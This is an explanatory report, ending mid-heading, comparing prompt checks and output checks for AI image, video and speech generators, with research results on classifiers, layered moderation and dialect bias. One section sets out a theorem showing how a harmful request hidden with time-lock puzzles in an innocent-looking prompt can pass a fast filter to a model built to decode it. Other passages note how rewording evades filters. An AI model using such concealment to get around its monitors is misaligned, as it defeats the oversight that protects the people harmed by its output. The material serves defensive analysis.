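# Checking prompts versus checking outputs in the safety of AI image, video and speech generation

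## How a request becomes an image, and the points at which it can be checked

An image generator is a program that turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Related programs turn prompts into video clips or speech. Companies that offer these programs to the public forbid some kinds of output, including sexual images of minors, extremist material and compromising fakes of real people, and they run software to detect and block it. The software can examine the prompt before generation begins, the image while it is still forming, the finished output, or the prompt and output together. The choice matters to the people a forbidden picture would hurt, and also to ordinary users, because every check stops some harmless requests. The scale is also large, with people creating about 4 billion images a week using tools from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing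 Images 2.6* (2026).

### From a sentence to a picture

In an example from OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for software developers, a user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The request goes first to a chat model, a large language model that answers questions in text. The chat model in this example, GPT-6.2 Astra, writes a new prompt and passes it to a separate image model, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, which makes the picture. The guide's sample rewritten prompt describes both animals as "cute and friendly" and specifies that the otter wears the scarf, which the user's wording left unclear.

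OpenAI says the rewriting is meant to produce better pictures. But it leaves two prompts in the system, the user's and the chat model's, and checking one does not check the other. Rewriting could soften a harmful request, and it could also remove wording that revealed the user's purpose. OpenAI also lets developers skip this stage and send requests directly to the image model, so there is no chat model to decline them.

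Image models vary in design, but the classic design is the diffusion model, a close relative of the flow model. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is a convenient example because its internals are public. Its first component is a text encoder, a network that splits the prompt into at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each into a list of 768 numbers. Phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, so a prompt that avoids a forbidden word can still give the generator nearly the same instruction.

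The generator starts from random noise and removes it in repeated passes, the denoising steps. Many models take between 20 and 50, and some fast ones take fewer than five. The training behind this is simplest to write down for a flow model. Take a clean image x₀ and some random noise ε, and mix them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the encoded prompt, and learns to predict v = ε − x₀, the direction that leads from the image to the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with noise at t = 1 and walks the other way, a small distance Δ at a time:

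x_(t − Δ) = x_t − Δ · v

With 50 equal steps, Δ is 0.02. Older diffusion models mix image and noise in different proportions but run the same kind of loop.

Early steps tend to fix the layout, such as a gray mass leaning against a brown one, and later steps add details such as whiskers and the weave of the scarf. Software can therefore use the network's prediction to estimate the finished picture well before the last step, which makes it possible to stop a bad image early.

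Working directly on pixels takes a lot of computation, so Stable Diffusion's generator works on a compressed version of the image. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three color values each takes 786,432 numbers, while its compressed form takes 16,384, one forty-eighth as many. A decoder expands the compressed form into pixels at the end. An ordinary image classifier takes pixels as input, so it cannot check the image before then. Checking earlier requires either running the decoder on an unfinished image or training a classifier on the compressed form.

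OpenAI's own models may work differently. The company has described the safeguards of its current image models but not their architecture, and the generator it launched in March 2025 was not a diffusion model. OpenAI (2025) described it as autoregressive, meaning that it predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. Checks on the prompt and the finished picture work the same way for either design, but checks during generation differ because a half-finished diffusion image is a blurry version of the whole picture, whereas an autoregressive model that works from top to bottom would have a sharp upper half and nothing below it.

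### One model or two

The requests for the cat and the otter passed through two models, one for language and one for images. A unified multimodal model uses a single network to process and generate both text and images. OpenAI moved in this direction with GPT-4o. Its earlier DALL·E 3 was a separate image model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as part of GPT-4o's architecture, able to draw on everything the model has learned.

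The main difference for safety is that a chat model calling a separate image model has to send it a prompt in plain language, which a classifier can check before it reaches the image model. A unified model doesn't have to write this prompt. It can go from the user's words to the image through internal numbers that no outside classifier was built to read.

Even when a single model handles both text and images, a company can add a step where other software can intercept the request before the image is generated. OpenAI's image generator was native to the model, but the model still called it as the "4o image generation tool", and OpenAI placed its prompt classifiers after that call. Someone who downloads an open unified model and runs it at home has no such interception point unless they build one.

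A unified architecture does not guarantee that a model trained to refuse a harmful request in writing will also refuse to draw it, although unification raises that expectation. Training that changes the text a model writes may leave its images largely unchanged.

### Where a check can sit

There are five places to look, and at each of them something is still missing from view.

| What the check examines | When | What it cannot see |
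|---|---|---|
| The prompt, original or rewritten | Before generation | The picture |
| An uploaded image | Before generation | The change the user wants, unless it also reads the prompt |
| A partly formed image | During generation | Fine detail, such as small lettering or a recognizable face |
| The finished image | Before delivery | The request behind it |
| The prompt with the finished image | Before delivery | Anything outside the exchange, such as where the user will post the result |

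The first two make up the request, and a test of either or both is a prompt check. An output check tests the finished image alone, a joint check tests the request and output together, and a mid-generation check tests the partly formed image. These four checks look for harm. A consistency check instead tests whether the image shows what the user requested. An image that matches the request can still be harmful, while a mismatch, such as a cat wearing the otter's scarf, can be harmless.

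Uploaded images need particular care because an image and an instruction can be harmless separately but harmful together. For example, a user might upload an ordinary portrait of a politician and ask the model to put the man in handcuffs. The portrait is harmless, and so would be the instruction if the man were a cartoon burglar, but together they produce a fake photograph of an arrest. A classifier that checks only the portrait and another that checks only the instruction could therefore both let the request through.

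OpenAI lets developers show up to three partial images while the final one is still being generated. A check that runs only on the finished image comes too late for these previews, so a provider that streams them has to check them as well, or users may see content that the output check later withholds.

### The layers of a working system

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, lays out a system that uses most of these positions. (Images 2.6 followed in November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for it, so the layout here is that of the 2.5 release.) Had the user sent the cat and otter to this system, the request would have gone through the following:

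1. Language models compare the request with OpenAI's policies before the image model receives it. OpenAI's name for this layer is "upstream refusals".
2. A safety reasoning model, which OpenAI also refers to as a monitor, examines all the text and images that go into the image generation tool. If any of it violates policy, generation does not start. This is input blocking.
3. The image model produces the picture.
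4. The same monitor examines the final picture before the user sees it, and withholds it if it violates policy. This is output blocking.

The monitor is itself a multimodal model. OpenAI trained it to reason about content policies and, in the 2.5 version, about the intent behind a prompt, whereas a conventional classifier returns a label or a score. The card also mentions analyzing uploaded images and prompts together to catch malicious edits, which in principle solves the handcuffs problem. This is still a prompt check as defined above, since the images and the prompt both exist before generation. It is less clear whether the last layer is an output check or a joint check. A monitor that reasons about intent could use the prompt when it judges the picture, but the card describes output blocking only as a check of the final image.

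In OpenAI's tests of the previous version, the prompt and output layers each caught violating images that the other missed, which is at least a reason to keep both.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company tried to get the model to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert found a limited number of them accurate enough to be potentially useful. In response, OpenAI wrote a biological-risk policy for images and applied it to every input and output, and it kept both checks in version 2.5. It also reviews conversations after images are delivered and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse, which may prevent further images but cannot recall those the user already has.

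### Refusals and blocks

The model can refuse a request in its own words, or software around the model can block it by stopping the request or withholding the output, regardless of what the model would have done. The two can look much alike to the user, but they fail for different reasons. A refusal depends on the model's training and the conversation so far, while a block depends on a second system with its own weaknesses.

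OpenAI's terms do not follow the distinction between refusals and blocks, and they have changed over time. In March 2025 OpenAI listed "chat model refusals" as its first layer. These were refusals in the strict sense, because the chat model's safety training meant it could decline to start image generation. By April 2026 the first layer was called "upstream refusals" and used safety classifiers. In the 2.5 card it uses policy checks by language models. Both later versions are closer to blocks. Anyone comparing refusal rates across these documents, or with a laboratory test of a bare model, needs to know whether each figure counts refusals or blocks.

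When a block occurs, OpenAI's interface returns an error with the code "moderation_blocked". The error may also include whether the input or the output triggered the block, along with a broad category such as harassment or violence. The guide's example is a request for a poster humiliating a coworker. OpenAI withholds the classifiers' scores and internal labels, presumably because users could otherwise reword a prompt until its score fell.

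Besides refusing or blocking a harmful request, a system can turn it into a safe one. OpenAI trained Images 2.0 to do this in its "thinking" mode, where the system reasons before it generates an image. The system then carries out the safe request, so the user gets a different image from the one they asked for.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a check works. Recall is the share of violating cases that it catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags:

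recall = violating cases flagged ÷ all violating cases

false alarm rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 20 of them would produce a violating image. A check flags 18 of those 20, and also flags 49 of the 980 harmless requests. Its recall is 18 ÷ 20, or 90%, and its false alarm rate is 49 ÷ 980, or 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that would produce a violating image, is only 18 ÷ 67, or about 27%. Precision can be this low, even with a low false alarm rate, when harmful requests are rare. At 4 billion images a week, nearly all of them harmless, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would mean about four million mistaken flags a week.

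Neither recall nor the false alarm rate means much alone, since a check that flags everything has perfect recall. Many checks produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold at which to act. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model of this type, which accepts text and images and returns a yes-or-no flag along with a score for each category of harm. Stacking checks has a similar effect. If any layer can stop a request, the stack catches at least as much as its best layer and raises at least as many false alarms as its worst. The 2.0 and 2.5 system cards therefore leave out an important number, the false alarm rate for the stack.

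A check's measured catch rate also depends on whether the violating cases are prompts that ask for forbidden content or images that contain it. OpenAI counted images for the 2.0 release. An automated grader judged each image ten times, the consensus determined which were violating, and OpenAI then measured how many of those each layer had caught, including the prompt layer. Under this definition, blocking a request for forbidden content doesn't count as a catch if the resulting image would have been harmless. Someone who thinks the provider should refuse such requests anyway would want to include them in the denominator.

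### Sound and moving pictures

Speech and video generation also start with a request and end with an output, but the output plays over time. A voice assistant usually starts playing its answer before it has generated the last word. Checking the whole recording first would make the user wait in silence, so a live service has to check the speech as it generates it, and the listener may hear the start of something before the service cuts it off.

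A simple way to check speech is to transcribe it and run a text check on the transcript. This catches forbidden words but misses whose voice it is, whether the tone is menacing or sexual, and any background sounds. For example, if a cloned voice asks a grandmother to send money to a new account, the transcript can look harmless.

The shortcut for checking video is to examine a sample of still frames. The sample can miss an image that appears only briefly, or a harm that depends on the order of events when each frame is harmless by itself. Video may also have a soundtrack, which needs a separate check. Image services are starting to produce moving images too. OpenAI's interface now generates animated images of 2 to 16 frames and delivers them only when complete, which leaves time to check every frame. Checking every frame is easy at that length but harder for ordinary video, which has more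 than a thousand frames per minute.

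## The case for checking the prompt

A user may request even a long video in a single sentence, so checking the prompt takes about as little work for a video as for a picture or a voice recording. The check also runs before generation, so the provider spends no time generating output for a request that the check blocks.

The prompt can also contain facts that the finished picture lacks. In the earlier example of a fake arrest photograph, a classifier that checks only the picture can detect a man in handcuffs but cannot identify him as a real politician unless it recognizes his face. If the user typed his name, the prompt identifies him. A user may also state a person's age, which a classifier would otherwise have to estimate from the face, or the purpose of the picture. For example, someone might ask for a poster to humiliate a coworker, even though the poster alone might pass for an office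 joke.

An output check can only reject an image that already exists. For most forbidden content, this hardly matters if the software deletes the image before anyone sees it. But possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is itself a crime, and a provider that relied on an output check for these requests would have to create the material in order to reject it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes monitoring the company's services for attempts to sexualize children, and a prompt can reveal such an attempt before any image exists.

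Output checks are also hard to build for this category. One standard tool is hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends it to developers. It suits uploaded files, but a newly generated image will usually match nothing on the list. Finding new material takes a trained classifier. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market and argues that their makers face many hurdles to publishing rigorous tests. The underlying data is illegal to possess, which also limits academic researchers. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) left such material out of *No Safe Dose*, a study of how training data affects unsafe image generation, because they could not legally train or test on it. OpenAI now lists a model card for its own CSAM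 image classifier, so the published evidence may be improving. A prompt check needs only text for training and testing, which is much easier to hold lawfully. The case for a prompt check is very strong for this category, because no such image should be made and even a mediocre check prevents some.

### Word lists and trained classifiers

The simplest prompt check searches the prompt for words on a forbidden list and blocks the request if it finds one. This takes little computing power, and anyone can see why a request was blocked. But a list that contains "shoot" also blocks prompts about bamboo shoots and photo shoots, and it lets through violent scenes described in words that aren't on the list.

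A trained classifier scores the whole prompt. Its developers collect prompts, label each one harmful or harmless, and train a network on them. NSFW-T, an open-source example built on the small language network DistilBERT, produces one score between 0 and 1 and uses 0.5 as its threshold. OpenAI's free moderation model is another such classifier. With enough examples, a classifier can learn that bamboo is harmless, but it can also learn patterns that happen to match the labels in its training data and have nothing to do with harm.

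Live services favor small classifiers because they have to respond quickly, but small networks are worse at interpreting prompts. *InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, addresses this by attaching the classifier to the image generator's own text encoder. The generator has to encode the prompt anyway, so the classifier can use a large network's encoding without extra encoding work. The classifier sorts prompts into three grades. The system blocks unsafe prompts, passes benign ones unchanged, and adjusts the encoding of those in between to try to produce a safe picture close to what the user wanted.

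### Latent Guard and comparison by meaning

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, tried to keep the convenience of a word list without its dependence on exact words. Their method compares a prompt with a list of forbidden concepts in embedding space, that is, by the numbers that a text encoder assigns to each. A direct comparison works poorly because the other words in a prompt blur the result. In "a man gets murdered", three of the four words are harmless. The method therefore adds a small trainable layer on top of the generator's text encoder:

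1. A language model writes prompts around each of 578 harmful concepts. For "murder" it might write "a man gets murdered".
2. The language model rewrites each prompt without the harm, for example as "a man gets kissed".
3. The text encoder converts the concept and both prompts into numbers. The added layer then weighs each word of a prompt by its relevance to the concept, so that "murdered" counts for a lot and "a man gets" for little.
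4. Training pulls the harmful prompt toward its concept and pushes the harmless version away.

In use, the software computes a vector h_c for each concept c on the list and a vector h_p,c for the prompt as weighed against that concept. It blocks the prompt if, for any concept,

distance(h_c, h_p,c) < γ

where the distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and γ is the threshold. An operator can add a concept to the list without retraining anything, which an ordinary classifier does not allow.

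The harmless rewrites were essential. Liu and colleagues measured how often a random harmful prompt scored as more dangerous than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. On prompts with synonyms, the full method scored 0.914, but only 0.607 without the harmless rewrites in training. Apparently the layer must be trained on harmless prompts such as "a man gets kissed" to learn that mentioning a man doesn't make a prompt harmful.

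They also compared the method with other checks, on test sets that were half harmful and half harmless. These are the shares of prompts that each check classified correctly:

| Check | Harmful prompts use the listed word | Harmful prompts use a synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% |
| General-purpose text embeddings (BERTScore) | 63.2% | 54.9% |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 74.7% | 76.4% |
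| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% |

When prompts use synonyms for the listed words, the word list does little better than chance. Latent Guard's accuracy drops by only four points, and it checks a prompt in about a millisecond. It still depends on its list of concepts. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of them, accuracy on an outside set of prompts fell from 79.4% to 54.8%.

The labels behind these figures are somewhat doubtful. A prompt counts as harmful if a language model wrote it around a listed concept or a synonym. For the concept "scars", one example in the paper's supplement describes a girl proudly displaying her wounds after falling off her bike. A check can score well on such prompts by spotting the concept, whether or not the picture would hurt anyone. When Liu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate images from the prompts labelled harmful, automated detectors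 flagged only about 23% of the images. The detectors were not built for synthetic images and may have missed some harmful ones, but the gap between the labels and the detectors' results is still large. Liu and colleagues themselves recommend running a word list first, then Latent Guard, and then a filter on the finished image.

### Language models that apply a written policy

A language model can check a prompt much as a human moderator would. The provider gives it a policy in ordinary language, the request, and perhaps the preceding conversation. The model infers what the user wants, compares that with the policy, and returns a decision. To change the policy, the provider edits the text. A good enough model can also weigh context, allowing a picture of a deep cut for a first-aid leaflet but rejecting the same picture if it is meant to frighten a classmate.

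The language model in the table was early and small, so its accuracy of about 75% doesn't indicate what current models can do. The more lasting result is that it did no worse with synonyms than with the listed words. The first layer of OpenAI's system now works this way. OpenAI also reports that its evaluations now focus less on matching content to categories and more on judging whether a harmful output would result.

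That is the right target, but it is difficult for a system that has only the words of the prompt. Rewording can get a request past any of these checks because the filter and the generator process the same text differently. Even a perfect understanding of the prompt would not be enough to predict what the generator will produce.

### A prompt only predicts the picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same prompt can produce different pictures. *InGuard* notes that test prompts differ in how reliably they produce unsafe images. Six-CD, one collection of test prompts, includes only those that did so in at least four of five attempts. Even these prompts could produce a safe picture one time in five, so no prompt check could be right about every image, even one that interpreted every request correctly.

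Whether a prompt produces an unsafe image also depends on the generator. Friedrich and colleagues trained one type of image model on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, then gave each model the same 9,000 prompts designed to elicit unsafe images. A safety classifier flagged 18.3% of the images from the model whose training data contained no pictures labeled unsafe, and 29.2% from the model whose data contained the most. Even with the worst of these models, a filter that blocked all 9,000 prompts would have stopped more than two safe images for every unsafe one.

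These were small research models, but commercial and current open models vary too. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, one set of 3,112 prompts written to elicit forbidden content produced violating images 22.0% of the time in standard mode and 6.7% in thinking mode. The Alibaba team tried five recent open models on pornographic prompts derived from real images. An automated grader flagged between 30.5% and 76.9% of the resulting images, depending on the model. A provider that tunes a prompt check for one generator therefore has reason to retest it when the generator changes.

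The provider's goal determines whether it is a mistake to block a prompt that would have produced a safe picture. If the goal is to refuse people who ask for images of abuse, it doesn't matter what picture they would have received. If the goal is to stop harmful images, many of these blocks achieve nothing.

The opposite error occurs when a harmless prompt produces a harmful picture. In *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, Hao and Srinivasan (2024) define harm amplification as harm in the output that was not explicit in the request. They think it may be a greater risk than deliberate misuse because it reaches users who did not ask for it. A prompt check is unlikely to catch this harm because the prompt contains nothing harmful to detect.

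Friedrich and colleagues found between 5 and 15 unsafe images per 1,000 harmless prompts across their models, about what they would expect from the classifier's mistakes. The Alibaba team included harmless prompts written to come close to forbidden content, and the grader flagged at most 3.2% of the images in any group. So harm amplification is probably rare in current models, at least for the kinds of harm these graders detect. But a test with 1,000 prompts cannot distinguish a rate of one in ten thousand from zero, and at that rate, 4 billion images a week would include 400,000 harmful ones.

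Indirect descriptions can cause either error. A user can often get a generator to draw something by describing it without naming it. The Alibaba team tested a mild form of this with cartoon characters. Their policy forbids Doraemon, a Japanese robot cat, but allows lookalikes, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears". A check that is strict about resemblance would block the lookalike, while a check for the name would miss a description that does produce Doraemon. The generators mostly produced permitted images in this test, since the lookalikes belong to the harmless groups above. However, the prompts were meant to describe permitted characters, and someone who wanted Doraemon would word them differently.

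### The same request in another dialect

*Not Safe for All*, an August 2026 audit by Kim, Choi and Kim, tested whether prompt checks respond to the user's dialect as well as to what a request depicts. The audit began with 4,616 prompts in standard American English: 2,216 harmful requests from the T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark and 2,400 harmless image captions adapted into prompts. GPT-5.4 translated each into five other varieties of English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with its original. To check that the meaning had survived, Kim and colleagues had a second model translate the dialect prompts back, and found negligible changes in toxicity and content.

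They then ran NSFW-T, Latent Guard and OpenAI's moderation model on the text. The table shows the results that changed most for each filter:

| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | Latent Guard: harmful prompts caught | OpenAI moderation: harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American Vernacular | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
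| Chicano | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T's false alarm rate nearly tripled for Chicano English and doubled for African American Vernacular English. One prompt, describing a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it, scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American Vernacular English, well past the threshold. Latent Guard caught more harmful prompts in dialect, which Kim and colleagues call over-flagging even though a filter should catch such prompts. But its false alarms also rose in three of the dialects, and a filter's strictness should not depend on how the user speaks. OpenAI's model missed somewhat more harmful requests in dialect but raised almost no false alarms in any variety of English.

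Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were reacting to dialect or to unfamiliar text in general by adding random typos to the standard prompts until their embeddings had moved as far as those of the dialect versions. Typos changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate by about a tenth of a point, while Chicano English raised it by 28 points, so the filter was clearly reacting to the dialect. The evidence against OpenAI's model is weaker, because its detection rate fell by 4.6 points for Jamaican English but also by 2.8 points for typos alone.

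Indian English hardly changed the results, and Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that unfamiliar grammar is not the cause. For the harmful prompts, a simpler explanation is that the translations barely differed from the originals, with an average embedding similarity of 0.97 out of 1. The harmless prompts support their interpretation better, because the Indian and Singaporean versions differed about equally from standard English, but only the Singaporean ones noticeably increased NSFW-T's false alarms.

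Without safeguards, Stable Diffusion produced about equally toxic pictures from standard and dialect prompts. The image generator therefore does not appear to have the same bias, and a check on the finished image would be less exposed to it.

Better training data may remove most of the dialect bias from prompt checks too. Kim and colleagues retrained the network behind NSFW-T. When they used only standard English prompts, false alarm rates for the dialects differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, the average difference fell to about 0.1 points. This is encouraging, but the training and test prompts came from the same GPT-5.4 translations, which no native speakers reviewed and which vary less than real speech.

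Another possible remedy is to translate a request into standard English before checking it. Pladet (2024), in *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation*, found that DALL·E 3 blocked 95% of sexually explicit requests in English and 94% in Dutch. The system translated foreign prompts into English and then rewrote them. The translation may explain why the two rates are so close, though the thesis did not test the system without it.

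### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A provider can try to fix biased training data and narrow word lists, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some failures of prompt filters have no such fix. Their theorem concerns a language model that its operator does not trust. The filter's developers can send the model prompts and study its answers, but they cannot use its internal workings. The filter must let ordinary prompts through and run much faster than the model. Formally, if the model can run for about t steps, the filter gets fewer than t^ε, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the theorem does not specify. If ε were one half, a filter for a model with a trillion steps would get fewer than a million.

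The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create and slow to solve. The creator picks two large primes p and q, multiplies them to get n, and chooses a starting number r. The solution is

s = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. A solver has to square r, take the remainder, square the result, and so on t times, and as far as anyone knows the work cannot be sped up by running steps in parallel. The creator knows p and q and can take a shortcut:

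e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), and then s = r^e mod n

With p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver needs ten squarings to reach s = 16. The creator first reduces 2^10 = 1,024 to its remainder after division by 40, which is 24, and then computes 2^24 mod 55, which is also 16. If t were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, but the creator's exponent would still be below 40. (With numbers this small a solver could also just factor 55, which is why real puzzles use enormous primes.)

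A malicious user encrypts a harmful request, using the solution s to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The user then runs a program that writes ordinary prompts, but the program uses these bits wherever it would normally choose words at random. The result reads like any other prompt. A model built for the purpose can recover the bits from the words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can do at most slightly better than chance at telling this prompt from an innocent one, assuming that the puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe. The model almost always behaves normally on ordinary prompts, so testing it beforehand reveals little.

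The theorem therefore proves that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed purely theoretical. In other versions of the theorem, where the model cooperates with the malicious user through a secret or public key, even filters with far more computing time fail. These results are a good reason to distrust any guarantee that a fast filter will make an arbitrary model safe, but they don't show how many harmful prompts get past the filters on real services.

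The theorem applies only imperfectly to image generation, first because it assumes that the filter is weaker than the model. For text, Ball and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that if a trusted filter were as capable as the untrusted model, the operator could use the filter's technology and drop the model. But a language model that understands requests perfectly may be unable to generate images. A provider has good reason to put a large language model in front of a much smaller image generator, and the theorem's limit on computing time would then not hold.

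The generator would also have to decode the hidden message. Stable Diffusion accepts 77 tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000, so a prompt can hold at most about 1,200 bits, too few for an n of 2,048 bits, a common size in practical cryptography. It also wasn't trained to do modular arithmetic. A chat model in front of the generator could in principle do the decoding, but it would then have to write the harmful request as a plain prompt for the image model, and a second filter could check that prompt. The theorem comes closest to applying to a unified multimodal model, which can turn a disguised request into a picture without producing any intermediate text.

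Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filters that examine both the prompt and the model's answer, which this report calls joint checks. For any language model, they construct a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the original's safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof relies mostly on the standard of harm, which neither the model nor the filter can consult and which depends on a message locked inside the answer. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. Gore and nudity in a picture are mostly easy to recognize. An infographic on making a toxin is closer to the hard case, since OpenAI needed a bioweapons expert to judge such images.

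## The case for checking the finished output

A humiliating fake photograph does the same harm whatever prompt produced it. An output check examines the photograph itself, so a user cannot evade it by replacing a forbidden word with a synonym or describing an act without naming it. *EDGE-Shield* (Taniguchi, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) cites this independence from wording as a key advantage over prompt checks. If a prompt yields a safe picture on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next, a provider that checks outputs can deliver the first and withhold the second. Output checks can also catch harm amplification, such as a nude generated for someone who asked only for a portrait.

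In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate ten images from each of about 1,100 prompts designed to slip past conventional prompt filters. Their own output check flagged 20% of the 11,000 images, and they largely agreed with its verdicts when they inspected them by hand. They didn't run a prompt filter for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the roughly 2,200 flagged images a filter would have stopped.

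### From similarity scores to trained classifiers

Stable Diffusion's original safety checker, from 2022, works much like Latent Guard, except that it compares the picture, not the prompt, with a list of forbidden concepts. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that convert pictures and text into lists of numbers. CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption similar numbers. The checker stores the numbers for 20 concepts, such as "nude" and "porn". For each finished picture, the software computes a list of numbers v and withholds the picture if, for any stored concept c,

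cos(v, c) > γ_c

where γ_c is the threshold for that concept. The method needs no labeled images, but it covers only what is on the list.

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared the Stable Diffusion checker with seven others, using eleven categories of harm from OpenAI's policy for DALL·E. The Stable Diffusion checker and NudeNet, a network trained from scratch on labeled real-world images, cover only sexual content. Q16 covers nine categories, but not sexual content. It compares the numbers CLIP produces for a picture with two lists learned from photographs rated for their moral content, one for acceptable pictures and one for objectionable ones. Researchers often run Q16 and NudeNet together and treat a picture as unsafe if either flags it.

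Qu and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The check in the earlier example, with 90% recall and 27% precision, would score only 0.41. Q16 and NudeNet together scored 0.665 on the categories they cover. The test set contained about 10,000 images, half from the web and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. About 40% of them were unsafe. Harmful images are much rarer on a live service, so these classifiers would probably score lower there.

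The results for sexual content show what happened when classifiers moved from web images to generated ones:

| Classifier | What it learned from | F1, web images | F1, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | CLIP's general training | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | Web images | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Web images | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
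| LLaVA | General-purpose training | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose training | 0.866 | 0.827 |

MultiHeaded and LLaVA did better on generated pictures than on real ones, so generated pictures are not harder for every classifier. When Qu and colleagues grouped the mistakes, they noticed that the generated images often showed unsafe scenes in the style of a painting, or several small pictures arranged in a grid. To test whether these features caused the mistakes, they took unsafe photographs that the classifiers had caught, used Stable Diffusion to give them an increasingly strong oil-painting style, and also arranged them in grids of up to four by four. The classifiers generally missed more as the style grew stronger or the grid grew larger. However, this is fairly weak evidence about the causes, because only 17 original photographs and 153 variations remained after the researchers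 discarded those whose content had changed.

Some of the apparent misses reflect disagreement about policy. People differ on whether a painted nude is unsafe, and the three researchers who labeled the images reached only moderate agreement. The classifiers failed more clearly on hateful images. Q16 missed 31% of them. GPT-4V, an early vision model from OpenAI, missed 14% but also flagged 43% of the harmless images in that category. Both missed 58 of the same hateful images, some of which showed swastika tattoos.

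Newer output checks match human judgment much more often than older ones. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labeled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with them on 59.0% of the images, MultiHeaded on 73.5%, and a newer service, the Moderation API, on 89.2%. Research that uses the Stable Diffusion checker to represent all output checks therefore makes output checking look less accurate than it is.

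### Vision-language models with a written policy

A vision-language model takes both pictures and text as input, so it can apply a written policy to a picture much as a language model applies one to a prompt. LlavaGuard, for example, returns a rating, a category of harm and a short explanation. *ShieldGemma 2* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2025) describes a model that answers a yes-or-no question about one policy at a time and converts the answer into a probability.

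Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, use the same idea in a model with 3 billion parameters that produces a single word. If z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two answers, the picture's score is

s = e^(z_yes) ÷ (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

and the check flags the picture if s is above 0.5. With z_yes = 2 and z_no = 0, s is about 0.88. The model averaged an F1 of 0.838 on three image benchmarks, against 0.776 for the next best.

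Helff and colleagues trained LlavaGuard to follow a policy instead of reacting to anything that looked dangerous. They took images that violated the default policy, rewrote the policy to permit the category each image fell under, and relabeled the images as safe. The larger version of LlavaGuard reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe images) of 90.8%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4o and 66.9% for OpenAI's free moderation model. But the comparison used LlavaGuard's own test set, labeled under its own categories.

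Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested much more directly whether these models follow the policy they are given. They paired 265 images with several policies each, for 2,000 test cases, and nearly every image was acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. A nude, for example, might be acceptable in medical education but not in an app for families. Their main score gives credit only when a model correctly changes its verdict as the policy changes. Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, scored 1.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6. SafeGuard-VL, a model presented in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) and meant to adapt its verdicts to the policy, scored only 4.0.

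Song and colleagues trained a model on pairs of policies that require different verdicts on the same image, and the model scored 72.1. It was 86% accurate on policies similar to those it was trained on and 70% accurate on new ones, while people averaged 89% across both. A provider can easily edit the policy but can't assume that the model's verdicts will change to match.

### Training a judge on generated pictures

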